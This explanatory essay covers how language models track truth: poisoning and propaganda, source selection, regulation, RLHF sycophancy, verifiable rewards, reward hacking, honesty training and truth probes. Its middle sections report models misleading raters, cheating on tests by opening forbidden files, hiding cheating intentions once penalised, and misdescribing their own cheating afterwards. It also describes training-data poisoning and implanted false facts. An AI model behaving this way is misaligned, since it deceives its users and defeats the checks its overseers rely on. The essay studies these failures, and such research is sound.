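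Attackers could also plant documents in the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of malicious documents was enough to compromise models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The experiments tested planted misbehaviour rather than belief in false claims, but they undermine the assumption that a larger training set makes planted documents harmless.

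### Propaganda that reaches chatbots

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts 370 of them, with about six million articles in 2025. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia "engana" chatbots de IA* reports that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about false stories from the network, the chatbots repeated them as fact in 33% of cases in March 2025 and in half of cases in January 2026. The second test used only five stories. NewsGuard also chose stories it knew were false and circulating, so the figures don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in ordinary use.

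Journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot whether an attack on a flight school in Ukraine had killed a Dane. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. In Nozick's terms, this is a failure of adherence, because the answer changed with the language while the fact stayed the same. A developer who tested the chatbot only in English would have missed the error.

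The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models to questions about claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In the autumn, the press freedom group RSF also found chatbots passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

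This evidence doesn't establish that the propaganda entered through training data, because many chatbots also search the web while composing an answer. Searching gives them access to new facts, but also exposes them to new falsehoods. Demos describes how propagandists place false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find. Even if a developer removed every such page from the training data, a chatbot could still find one through a search and quote it.

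The network's direct influence may be smaller than its output suggests. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, they named the network as a source in only two cases. But the journalists warned that its claims can also reach chatbots through other sites, including Wikipedia. NDR also found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels, including those of Russian state media. Hundreds of thousands of articles may therefore come from far fewer sources.

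### Whether choosing sources requires already knowing the truth

Choosing training data raises an old sceptical problem. To pick reliable sources, a developer has to know which ones are usually right, and finding that out seems to require already knowing what is true. The OLMo 3 staff relied on this kind of knowledge when they chose benchmark answers and examples of good text. If they had chosen badly, their programs would have applied the mistake to trillions of tokens.

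Provenance, the record of where a text came from, answers only part of the objection. A developer can use it to discover that hundreds of sites belong to one network, and stop counting them as independent sources, without knowing whether their stories are true. But provenance doesn't show whether the network is reliable. People usually judge that by its past accuracy, and the objection applies to that judgment too.

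Agreement between independent sources does better, because it can reveal how reliable they are before anyone knows a single correct answer. Suppose that sources A, B and C answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions and that their errors are independent. If A is right on a share p of the questions, let a = 2p − 1, and define b and c in the same way for the other two. For any pair, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their two values. Writing AB for that difference between A and B, and so on, we get AB = ab, AC = ac and BC = bc, so

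a² = (AB × AC) / BC

If A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a² = 0.64 and a = 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. We have to assume that the sources are right more often than wrong, because three sources that were wrong as often as these are right would produce the same agreement rates. We need to know much less to make that assumption than to answer the questions.

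The method fails badly if one source copies another. Suppose A is still right on 90% of the questions, B is right on 70%, and C repeats whatever B says. The formula then implies that B and C are always right and that A is right only 66% of the time. A propaganda network that republishes the same Telegram posts under many names exploits this weakness. Somebody has to find out which sources copy others, and provenance records help with that, though they aren't enough to establish what is true.

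Developers can check sources against later events, which the sources can't influence by copying one another. For example, they can compare what a newspaper predicted in 2024 with what happened in 2025, and give more weight to newspapers that did well. However, a newspaper that predicts elections well may be careless about medicine, and many historical claims will never be tested decisively.

The objection therefore holds against anyone who claims to choose data without assuming anything. It is much weaker against a developer who starts from modest assumptions and corrects them as evidence comes in. It is most serious for disputed questions that have few independent sources and that no expected event will settle. For these questions, the choice of data depends largely on somebody's judgement, and governments have taken an interest in whose judgement that should be.

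### Truth as a legal requirement

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), restricting which language models US federal agencies may buy. The models must be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which means they must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

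One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as the Pope and the Vikings, in the pictures it made. Such pictures are inaccurate whatever one's politics. But the order also treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of a destructive ideology. How much unconscious bias affects behaviour is partly a question for evidence. Classing the idea as ideology in advance gives vendors a reason to worry about their models' output on the subject, whatever the evidence shows.

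The White House Office of Management and Budget set out the details in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), which gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary "card" about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report violations. A vendor can apparently meet these requirements without a separate account of its training data, although agencies may ask for more. A critique in Lawfare objects that vendors can evaluate themselves.

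The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has since softened the language in a new contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and that contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *'Hallelujah'* that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. The executive order remains in force, and the budget office's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* says formal rulemaking on the clause, with public comment,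 should follow.

The American rules concentrate on a model's answers, while Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the data. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must have suitable practices for dealing with the data's origin, cleaning, labelling and any gaps. They must also state what they assume the data measure. This requirement is useful because error-free data can still mislead. A police database may record every arrest correctly, but arrests are an imperfect measure of crime.

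Developers must also look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If police patrol the districts where a model predicts crime, they will make more arrests there, and the next round of data will seem to confirm the prediction. Deciding what makes data representative also involves a political choice, since a hiring system's data could represent past applicants or everyone who might apply.

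These rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028. Article 10 will not apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless the chatbot is part of a high-risk system.

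## What rewards after pretraining teach

A pretrained model will continue both true and false text, however carefully its developers prepared the data. In post-training, developers change this mainly with rewards. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. What the model learns from this process, called reinforcement learning, depends on what the score measures.

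### How ratings become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's opinions. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. **Comparison.** The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect a large number of these choices.
2. **Reward model.** Developers train a second network to predict the choices. It gives each reply y a score r(y), and training adjusts the scores to fit the formula P(rater prefers y to y′) = 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). If two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split between raters. If one leads by a point, it predicts that 73% will choose it.
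3. **Optimisation.** Developers adjust the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result. Each reply's old probability is multiplied by e^(β × r), and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes.

The score predicts what a rater would choose, so a reply's truth affects it only if raters can recognise the truth and prefer it. Suppose a user asks when a ship sank, and the right answer is 1912. Reply A is "Probably 1912, but I'm not certain", and reply B is "It sank in 1913." A fifth of the raters know the date and choose A. The others can't tell, and three-quarters of them choose B because it sounds surer. B wins 60% of the comparisons, so its score is higher than A's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

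If the model originally gave the two replies equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give the wrong one 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred that reply. With β = 5, it gives the wrong one 88% of the time. The outcome also depends heavily on who the raters are. If more than a third of them had known the date, most would have preferred A.

### When approval and truth come apart

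Researchers first studied this problem as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, they found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

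Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because the model has argued for it well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring correctness separately from approval. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. After RLHF, raters approved of its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With one of the two reward models, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

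The models were small and the raters had little time, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But the result is still worrying for anyone who plans to check a model by reading its explanations, because the training made the explanations more persuasive without making the answers better.

*Machine Bullshit* tested a small model, Llama-3-8b, as the assistant in a simulated shop, before and after training on user satisfaction. The assistant could see data about the products, while the customer could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the data showed about whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted, and counted how often the assistant claimed that it did.

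| What the data showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Peirce's measure for tornado forecasts also applies here. Subtracting the false alarms in the last row from the correct claims in the first gives 0.76 before training and 0.30 after. More than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before, so a developer who looked only at satisfaction would have called the training a success.

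The researchers also wanted to know whether the model was claiming things it didn't believe. They estimated its belief p from the probability it gave to "true" on a multiple-choice question, and recorded its claim y as 1 or 0. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is one minus the absolute value of the correlation between a model's beliefs and its claims. Suppose a model's beliefs that four products have a feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims the feature for only the first two, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. Claiming it for only the first and third instead gives an index of 0.86. A liar who always says the opposite of what she believes also gets 0.01, which fits Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth. Training raised the index by 0.285.

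The index measures whether claims follow beliefs, so a model that sincerely reports false beliefs gets a low score. It also can't be calculated for a model that says yes every time, because claims that never vary can't be correlated with anything. In the shop, though, the other figures support the same conclusion. The estimated harm that true but misleading statements did to customers' decisions also nearly doubled.

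### Why training amplifies agreement

These studies compared models before and after training, which leaves open when ratings will make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues derived a condition. Let p be how often the starting model agrees with a user's false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(β × r) over its agreeing and correcting replies. If Z is the average over all its replies, training changes the rate of agreement by

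p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

So agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the user in the shipwreck example had suggested 1913, reply B would have been the agreeing one. With β = 5, a model that agreed 50% of the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterward, while one that started at 2% would reach 13%. A model that already gives the correct answer a high probability has less sycophancy for training to amplify.

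Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions, then generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. When the researchers then generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others. So on most questions, training on ratings should push a model towards the truth.

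One proposed fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level before training. This has been proved to be the smallest change that works, but it hasn't been tested in training. It also requires a program that can detect agreement, including implied agreement. The problem may be worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a misconception will prefer to see it confirmed.

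Newer models are still somewhat sycophantic. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without telling them what the user believed or had invested in. The score is the shift towards the user's position as a percentage of the largest possible shift. A model that moves from 40% to 46% for a user who expects the event scores 10, because it moved 6 points out of a possible 60. In September 2026, scores ranged from 9 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to 35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The user's investment does not make the event more likely, so any shift is a failure of adherence.

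Reynolds describes sycophancy as accurate tracking of the wrong target. There are also facts about what raters approve of, and RLHF can make a model's answers depend on them very closely.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. It compares the model's final answer with a known one, runs the model's code against unit tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker. The model gets a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Developers call this a verifiable reward.

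In the shipwreck example, a program that looks for "1912" gives reply A a 1 and reply B a 0, however sure B sounds. The check still relies on human judgement, because a person supplied the correct date, but they did so before the model answered, so persuasive wording can't change it. Shapira and colleagues note that if a reward of this kind favours wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly. A reward learned from ratings, however, can favour wrong answers even when it predicts the raters perfectly.

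Many of the recent gains in AI reasoning have come from verifiable rewards, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Systems trained with reinforcement learning have solved long-standing mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to do more than sound right.

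But the reward covers only what the program tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* points out that when there are too few tests, honest attempts with bugs also pass. In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. This reward matched human raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched one another. Training on this shallow automatic check had much the same effect as training on a hurried rater's approval: raters approved of 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but the share that passed all the tests barely rose.

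The check also stops correcting mistakes once training ends. Reynolds gives the example of a model that learned arithmetic from a checker but still can't verify whether today's figure is right.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A model can also pass a check by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, describes cases in which models modified the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer to the problem. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a set of programming problems designed so that models can get a high score without solving them.

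Verifiable rewards do not automatically lead models to cheat. EleutherAI's researchers deliberately trained models with a check that could be fooled, and found that cheating developed very slowly, if at all, unless they prompted the models to look for loopholes. They could not get models to cheat at high rates in any training run they had the resources to study. Larger models may behave differently. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer opportunities to cheat than newer models did, and took fewer of those they found.

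Their benchmark plants opportunities to cheat. In one task, a model has to work out from visual clues where somebody took a photograph, and the image's metadata mentions a file containing the coordinates. Noticing the mention doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file does. In another task, Claude Opus 5 failed seven times to design a protein. It found a colleague's designs, wrote that it should not look at them, and opened the file in its next step. Scores averaged over ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Telling models not to cheat often helped, but not reliably.

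A model can cheat and still give a correct answer. The coordinates in the file are correct, so a model that copies them will answer more accurately than one that guesses from the photograph. But its score becomes misleading, because people read it as a measure of how well the model can locate photographs. METR, an independent evaluator, had this problem when it estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to The Decoder, the estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable. When a model cheats on coding tasks, the output itself is often bad too, since a program written to fool the tests may fail on everything else.

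The most recent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan, a security startup, launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are lower than the same models' scores in *CheatBench*, but the tests differ, and Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both. This range suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model.

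Even the lowest rate may be too high for some uses. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that the target should be very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent with 100 opportunities in a day and a 0.8% chance of cheating on each would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once. A low score also shows only that a model rarely cheated in the situations the testers had thought of.

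Models' own accounts of their cheating are also unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for actions that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When the institute asked the models about these actions afterwards, they described them as wrong less than half the time.

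### Training for honesty

Since ratings reward approval and automatic checks reward passing, some developers have tried to reward honesty itself. The simplest method is to change the scoring. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model should always guess, because "I don't know" never scores anything. If a wrong answer instead loses c points and "I don't know" still scores 0, a model with probability p of being right scores p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above c/(1 + c). With c = 3, that threshold is 75%.

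Caution can reduce a model's hallucinations, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported running their safety evaluations on each other's models. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of uncertain questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and hallucinated more, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A user might reasonably prefer either behavior, depending on how much harm a wrong answer would do. OpenAI said at the time that its next model, GPT-5, was substantially better on both sycophancy and hallucination.

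Models can game a reward for honesty too. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run partly because models had learned to earn such a reward with excessive disclaimers. If every answer carries a warning, the reader can't tell which ones to doubt.

Punishing dishonesty can also backfire. In an experiment from March 2025, OpenAI's researchers used one model to read the written reasoning of another that was cheating on coding tasks. The second model often wrote openly about cheating ("Let's hack"). When the researchers penalised it for writing such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating, as Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports.

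Anthropic also trains its models on a written statement of principles. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the model should say only what it believes to be true, express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and admit when it doesn't know. It should never tell white lies or deliberately mislead with true statements. Written principles could avoid some of raters' biases, but someone still has to judge whether a reply follows them.

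It is hard to say how much difference the constitution has made. In tests by Phan and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9 for sycophancy and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored 9, and OpenAI does not train its models on Anthropic's constitution. In the tests of cheating, Opus 5.5 never copied a competitor's work when preparing documents for a client, while Fable 5.1 tried to every time. If both Claude models learned from the same principles, something else in their training must explain the difference.

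Honesty is harder to reward than correctness because an honest mistake and a lie can consist of exactly the same words. To reward one and penalise the other, a developer needs independent evidence of what the model took to be true.

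## Looking inside a model for a representation of truth

Asking a model what it took to be true doesn't settle the matter, because its reply is as open to doubt as its other output. Levinstein and Herrmann consider looking for the answer in its internal activity instead. If a language model marks sentences as true or false while choosing its words, a probe might detect the mark even when its words don't reveal it. Probes recovered the board from Othello-GPT in much the same way. Truth is harder to probe for, because anyone can check the position of a disc, but people would most like to use a truth probe on sentences they can't check.

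### How to build a truth probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect statements that people know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
2. Give each statement to the model and record the activity at one layer, usually for the last token. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the end of a sentence can reflect all of it.
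3. Train a classifier to predict "true" or "false" from the recorded numbers alone, without the sentence.
4. Test the classifier on a topic that was absent from its training.
5. Change the model's activity in the way the classifier associates with truth or falsehood, and see whether the model's answers change.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

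P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here h is the list of numbers recorded for a statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and w is the list of weights that the probe learns. In one of the models studied, each list has 4,096 numbers. If each list had only two, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (1, 0.5), the weighted sum would be 1.5 and the probe would give the statement an 82% chance of being true. Researchers call w a "truth direction" because the probe measures how far h − μ lies along it.

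### Early successes and the word "not"

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without any labels. They used pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and adjusted the probe's outputs p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second penalises one that answers 0.5 to everything. The probe's accuracy was often above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers, which suggested that models sometimes encode the right answer but output the wrong one. But it was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

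In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements labeled true or false on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained probes on five subjects, and the probes classified statements about the sixth with good accuracy. Later that year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a much simpler probe transferred across topics. Its direction is the average activity for true statements minus the average for false ones.

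Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the first two methods on LLaMA, a model with 33 billion parameters. The labelled probes again did well, but they did worse on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the accuracy over three layers.

| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
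| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data even included the original versions of the test statements. An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50% would have been, because a probe that detected nothing would be right half the time, while one that responded to "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belonging together and ignored the "not" would be wrong nearly every time.

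The unlabelled probes scored between 50% and 57%. Most had learned to detect negation. In the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for statements without a "not" and 0.035 for statements with one. A probe that gives 0.97 to every original statement and 0.03 to every negated one has a loss of only 0.0009, even though about half the statements in each group are false.

Poulis and colleagues later found one cause of such failures. In a 32-layer Llama model, they trained a probe at layers 4 to 10 on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". It got these almost entirely right, but it got sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost entirely backwards. Apparently, the model had not yet combined the fact with the "not" in these early layers. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. This can't explain the failure Levinstein and Herrmann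 found, since they used late layers of an older model.

Other changes also make probes less reliable. Poulis and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82, so the model did encode something about those statements. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the direction that probes found. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in presentation degrade several types of truth probe.

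### What else a probe could be detecting

Researchers can add negations to the training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that the data can contain only statements that people can label with confidence. Such statements also tend to be widely believed, easy to look up and found in textbooks. If every true statement in the data is a common belief and no false one is, a probe for common belief will score exactly as well as a probe for truth. It will score better if the labels contain popular errors. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the claim that humans have five senses, which many people believe but isn't clearly true.

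Training a probe without labels doesn't solve the problem. The probabilities that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1, so a probe for common belief can satisfy Burns's consistency term perfectly.

Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model, trained probes on ordinary general knowledge, and applied the probes to the altered models. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. That makes them useful for learning what a model has absorbed from its training, but unreliable for checking a fact such as how hot an oven should be.

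The probes gave similar results when the researchers merely put the false claim in the prompt, although prompted models often stopped asserting the claim when challenged. So a probe can also classify a claim as true when a challenge would easily change the model's answer.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter probe, trained partly on true and false implanted facts, on a smaller model. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but it caught none about events after the model's training data ended and missed three of the five about earlier events. Where it succeeded, it may have been detecting a quirk of the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

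A probe that accurately identifies true statements may still misrepresent what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on his uncle's answers, but they aren't his uncle's opinions. Researchers likewise train a probe for accuracy, whether or not the model uses the information the probe extracts.

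### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most probes rest on mistaken assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single scale, which leaves no place for statements about which a model has learned nothing. Another is that people's labels show what the model has learned. People can check on a map whether Bissau is in Congo, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no representation of the answer for a probe to find. Most probes also use only the last token, although a representation of whether "The city of Riga is in Latvia" is true could appear at "Latvia" and fade by the full stop.

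To test probes without these assumptions, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad assembled three datasets totaling 22,655 statements. The statements concern cities and their countries, drugs and the conditions they treat, and words and their synonyms. About half are negated. They invented names to create statements that are neither true nor false for a model, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

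Their classifier examines every token and learns which ones carry the signal. It consists of three detectors, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", whose scores z it converts into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 0 and 1 become 67%, 9% and 24%. Conformal prediction then uses labelled examples to produce a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. If the set contains both "true" and "false", the classifier is uncertain.

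The researchers compared this classifier with five alternatives on 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Three were true-or-false probes, including Marks and Tegmark's. To allow these probes a "neither" result, the researchers added conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels, and counted a statement as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one label. The probes were still only moderately accurate on the topic they had trained on, and did worse on other topics and when applied to whole sentences. They often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence. Asking the model directly worked better in some settings, although the models tended to favour one answer. A simpler three-way classifier did as well as the new one on the last token but transferred less well to new topics.

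The researchers also pushed each model's activity along the "true" direction just before the word that completes a statement, and measured how much more this affected the correct word than a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for the new classifier's direction and 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's. Another true-or-false probe reached 0.41 despite transferring poorly, so a direction can influence a model's output without reliably indicating truth. The new classifier's directions for "true" and "false" were also far from exact opposites, so a low score for truth isn't necessarily evidence that a model has encoded a statement as false.

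These results are good evidence against the common probes, at least for simple English sentences linking two things, but weaker evidence that models encode "neither". A detector could learn to respond to unfamiliar names like "Staakess" instead of to missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements need further validation. A harder test would use familiar words in a claim nobody could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

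A later study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), also sorts statements three ways. It assumes the model believes any statement its probe classifies as true, even if the statement is false. This method allows for mistaken beliefs, but it also counts every error by the probe as a belief of the model.

### Four standards for a belief

The example about Staakess raises the question of what a probe must find before we should call it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, which a representation can each meet to varying degrees. Marks and Tegmark's probe is a good one to apply them to because several groups have tested it.

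*Accuracy* requires the probe's verdicts to be mostly right on matters where the model ought to have true beliefs, since the point of attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it does well. The probe meets this standard reasonably well on simple facts, but nobody can apply it to disputed claims, such as whether humans have free will.

*Coherence* requires the probe's verdicts to be consistent with each other. If "Paris is in France" gets a high score, "Paris is not in France" should get a low one, and rewording either statement should not change its score. The probe does worse on this criterion. Marks and Tegmark found that, in some cases, positive and negated statements about cities had different truth directions.

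*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. The probe's weak transfer in the 16-model comparison counts against uniformity, though Herrmann and Levinstein regard this standard as partly practical. A model could track truth differently for each subject, which would make its beliefs very hard for people to read. Better decoding methods might reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss.

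*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when it chooses its output. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether statements were true while they altered its activity along the direction they had found. The probe's direction affects output, but it had the smallest effect of the four directions that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested. Use is also hard to test for beliefs in general, because honest and deceptive models both do better with true beliefs but use them for opposite purposes.

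A probe's score can also depend on parts of a network that have little to do with its output. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the parts that contributed only to a concept probe's score made the score collapse but usually left the model's output unchanged. Removing the parts that contributed only to the output changed the output every time.

By this standard, Marks and Tegmark's probe detects something slightly like a belief about simple facts, which is too little to support general claims about what a model believes.

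### Where a truth signal could come from

Pretraining rewards predicting text whether or not it is true, but representing truth may still help a model predict. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that false statements tend to occur together. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

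They tested the idea in an artificial world where each training example names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, such as a country and its capital. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is reading lowers a model's loss on the second attribute by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

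The saving is 0.69 when half the examples are true and only 0.056 when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer transformer to learn to distinguish true examples from false ones. When trained on 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and it then predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first one. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly tell true examples from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after reading a false one.

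The signal arises when the network compares the attribute it has memorised with the one in the text. It combines the two, and if they match, they largely cancel and leave a vector (a list of numbers) with a smaller magnitude. The network then rescales all vectors to a standard magnitude, which turns the difference in magnitude into a difference in direction that a linear probe can detect. The rescaling also makes the next prediction more confident after a match.

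Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text, shows signs of something similar. The correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less probable when the sentence followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the average for true statements tended to raise the probability again.

It is less certain whether falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same news article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an article that accurately reports two cancelled meetings could receive two "certain-false" labels without containing a falsehood.

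In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is the one that usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so the model would represent a common enough falsehood as true. This fits what happened with the implanted facts. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as one possible origin of the truth signal, and probably not the only one, but it shows that a model can develop a clean signal by comparing text with its own memory.

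### Tests on larger models

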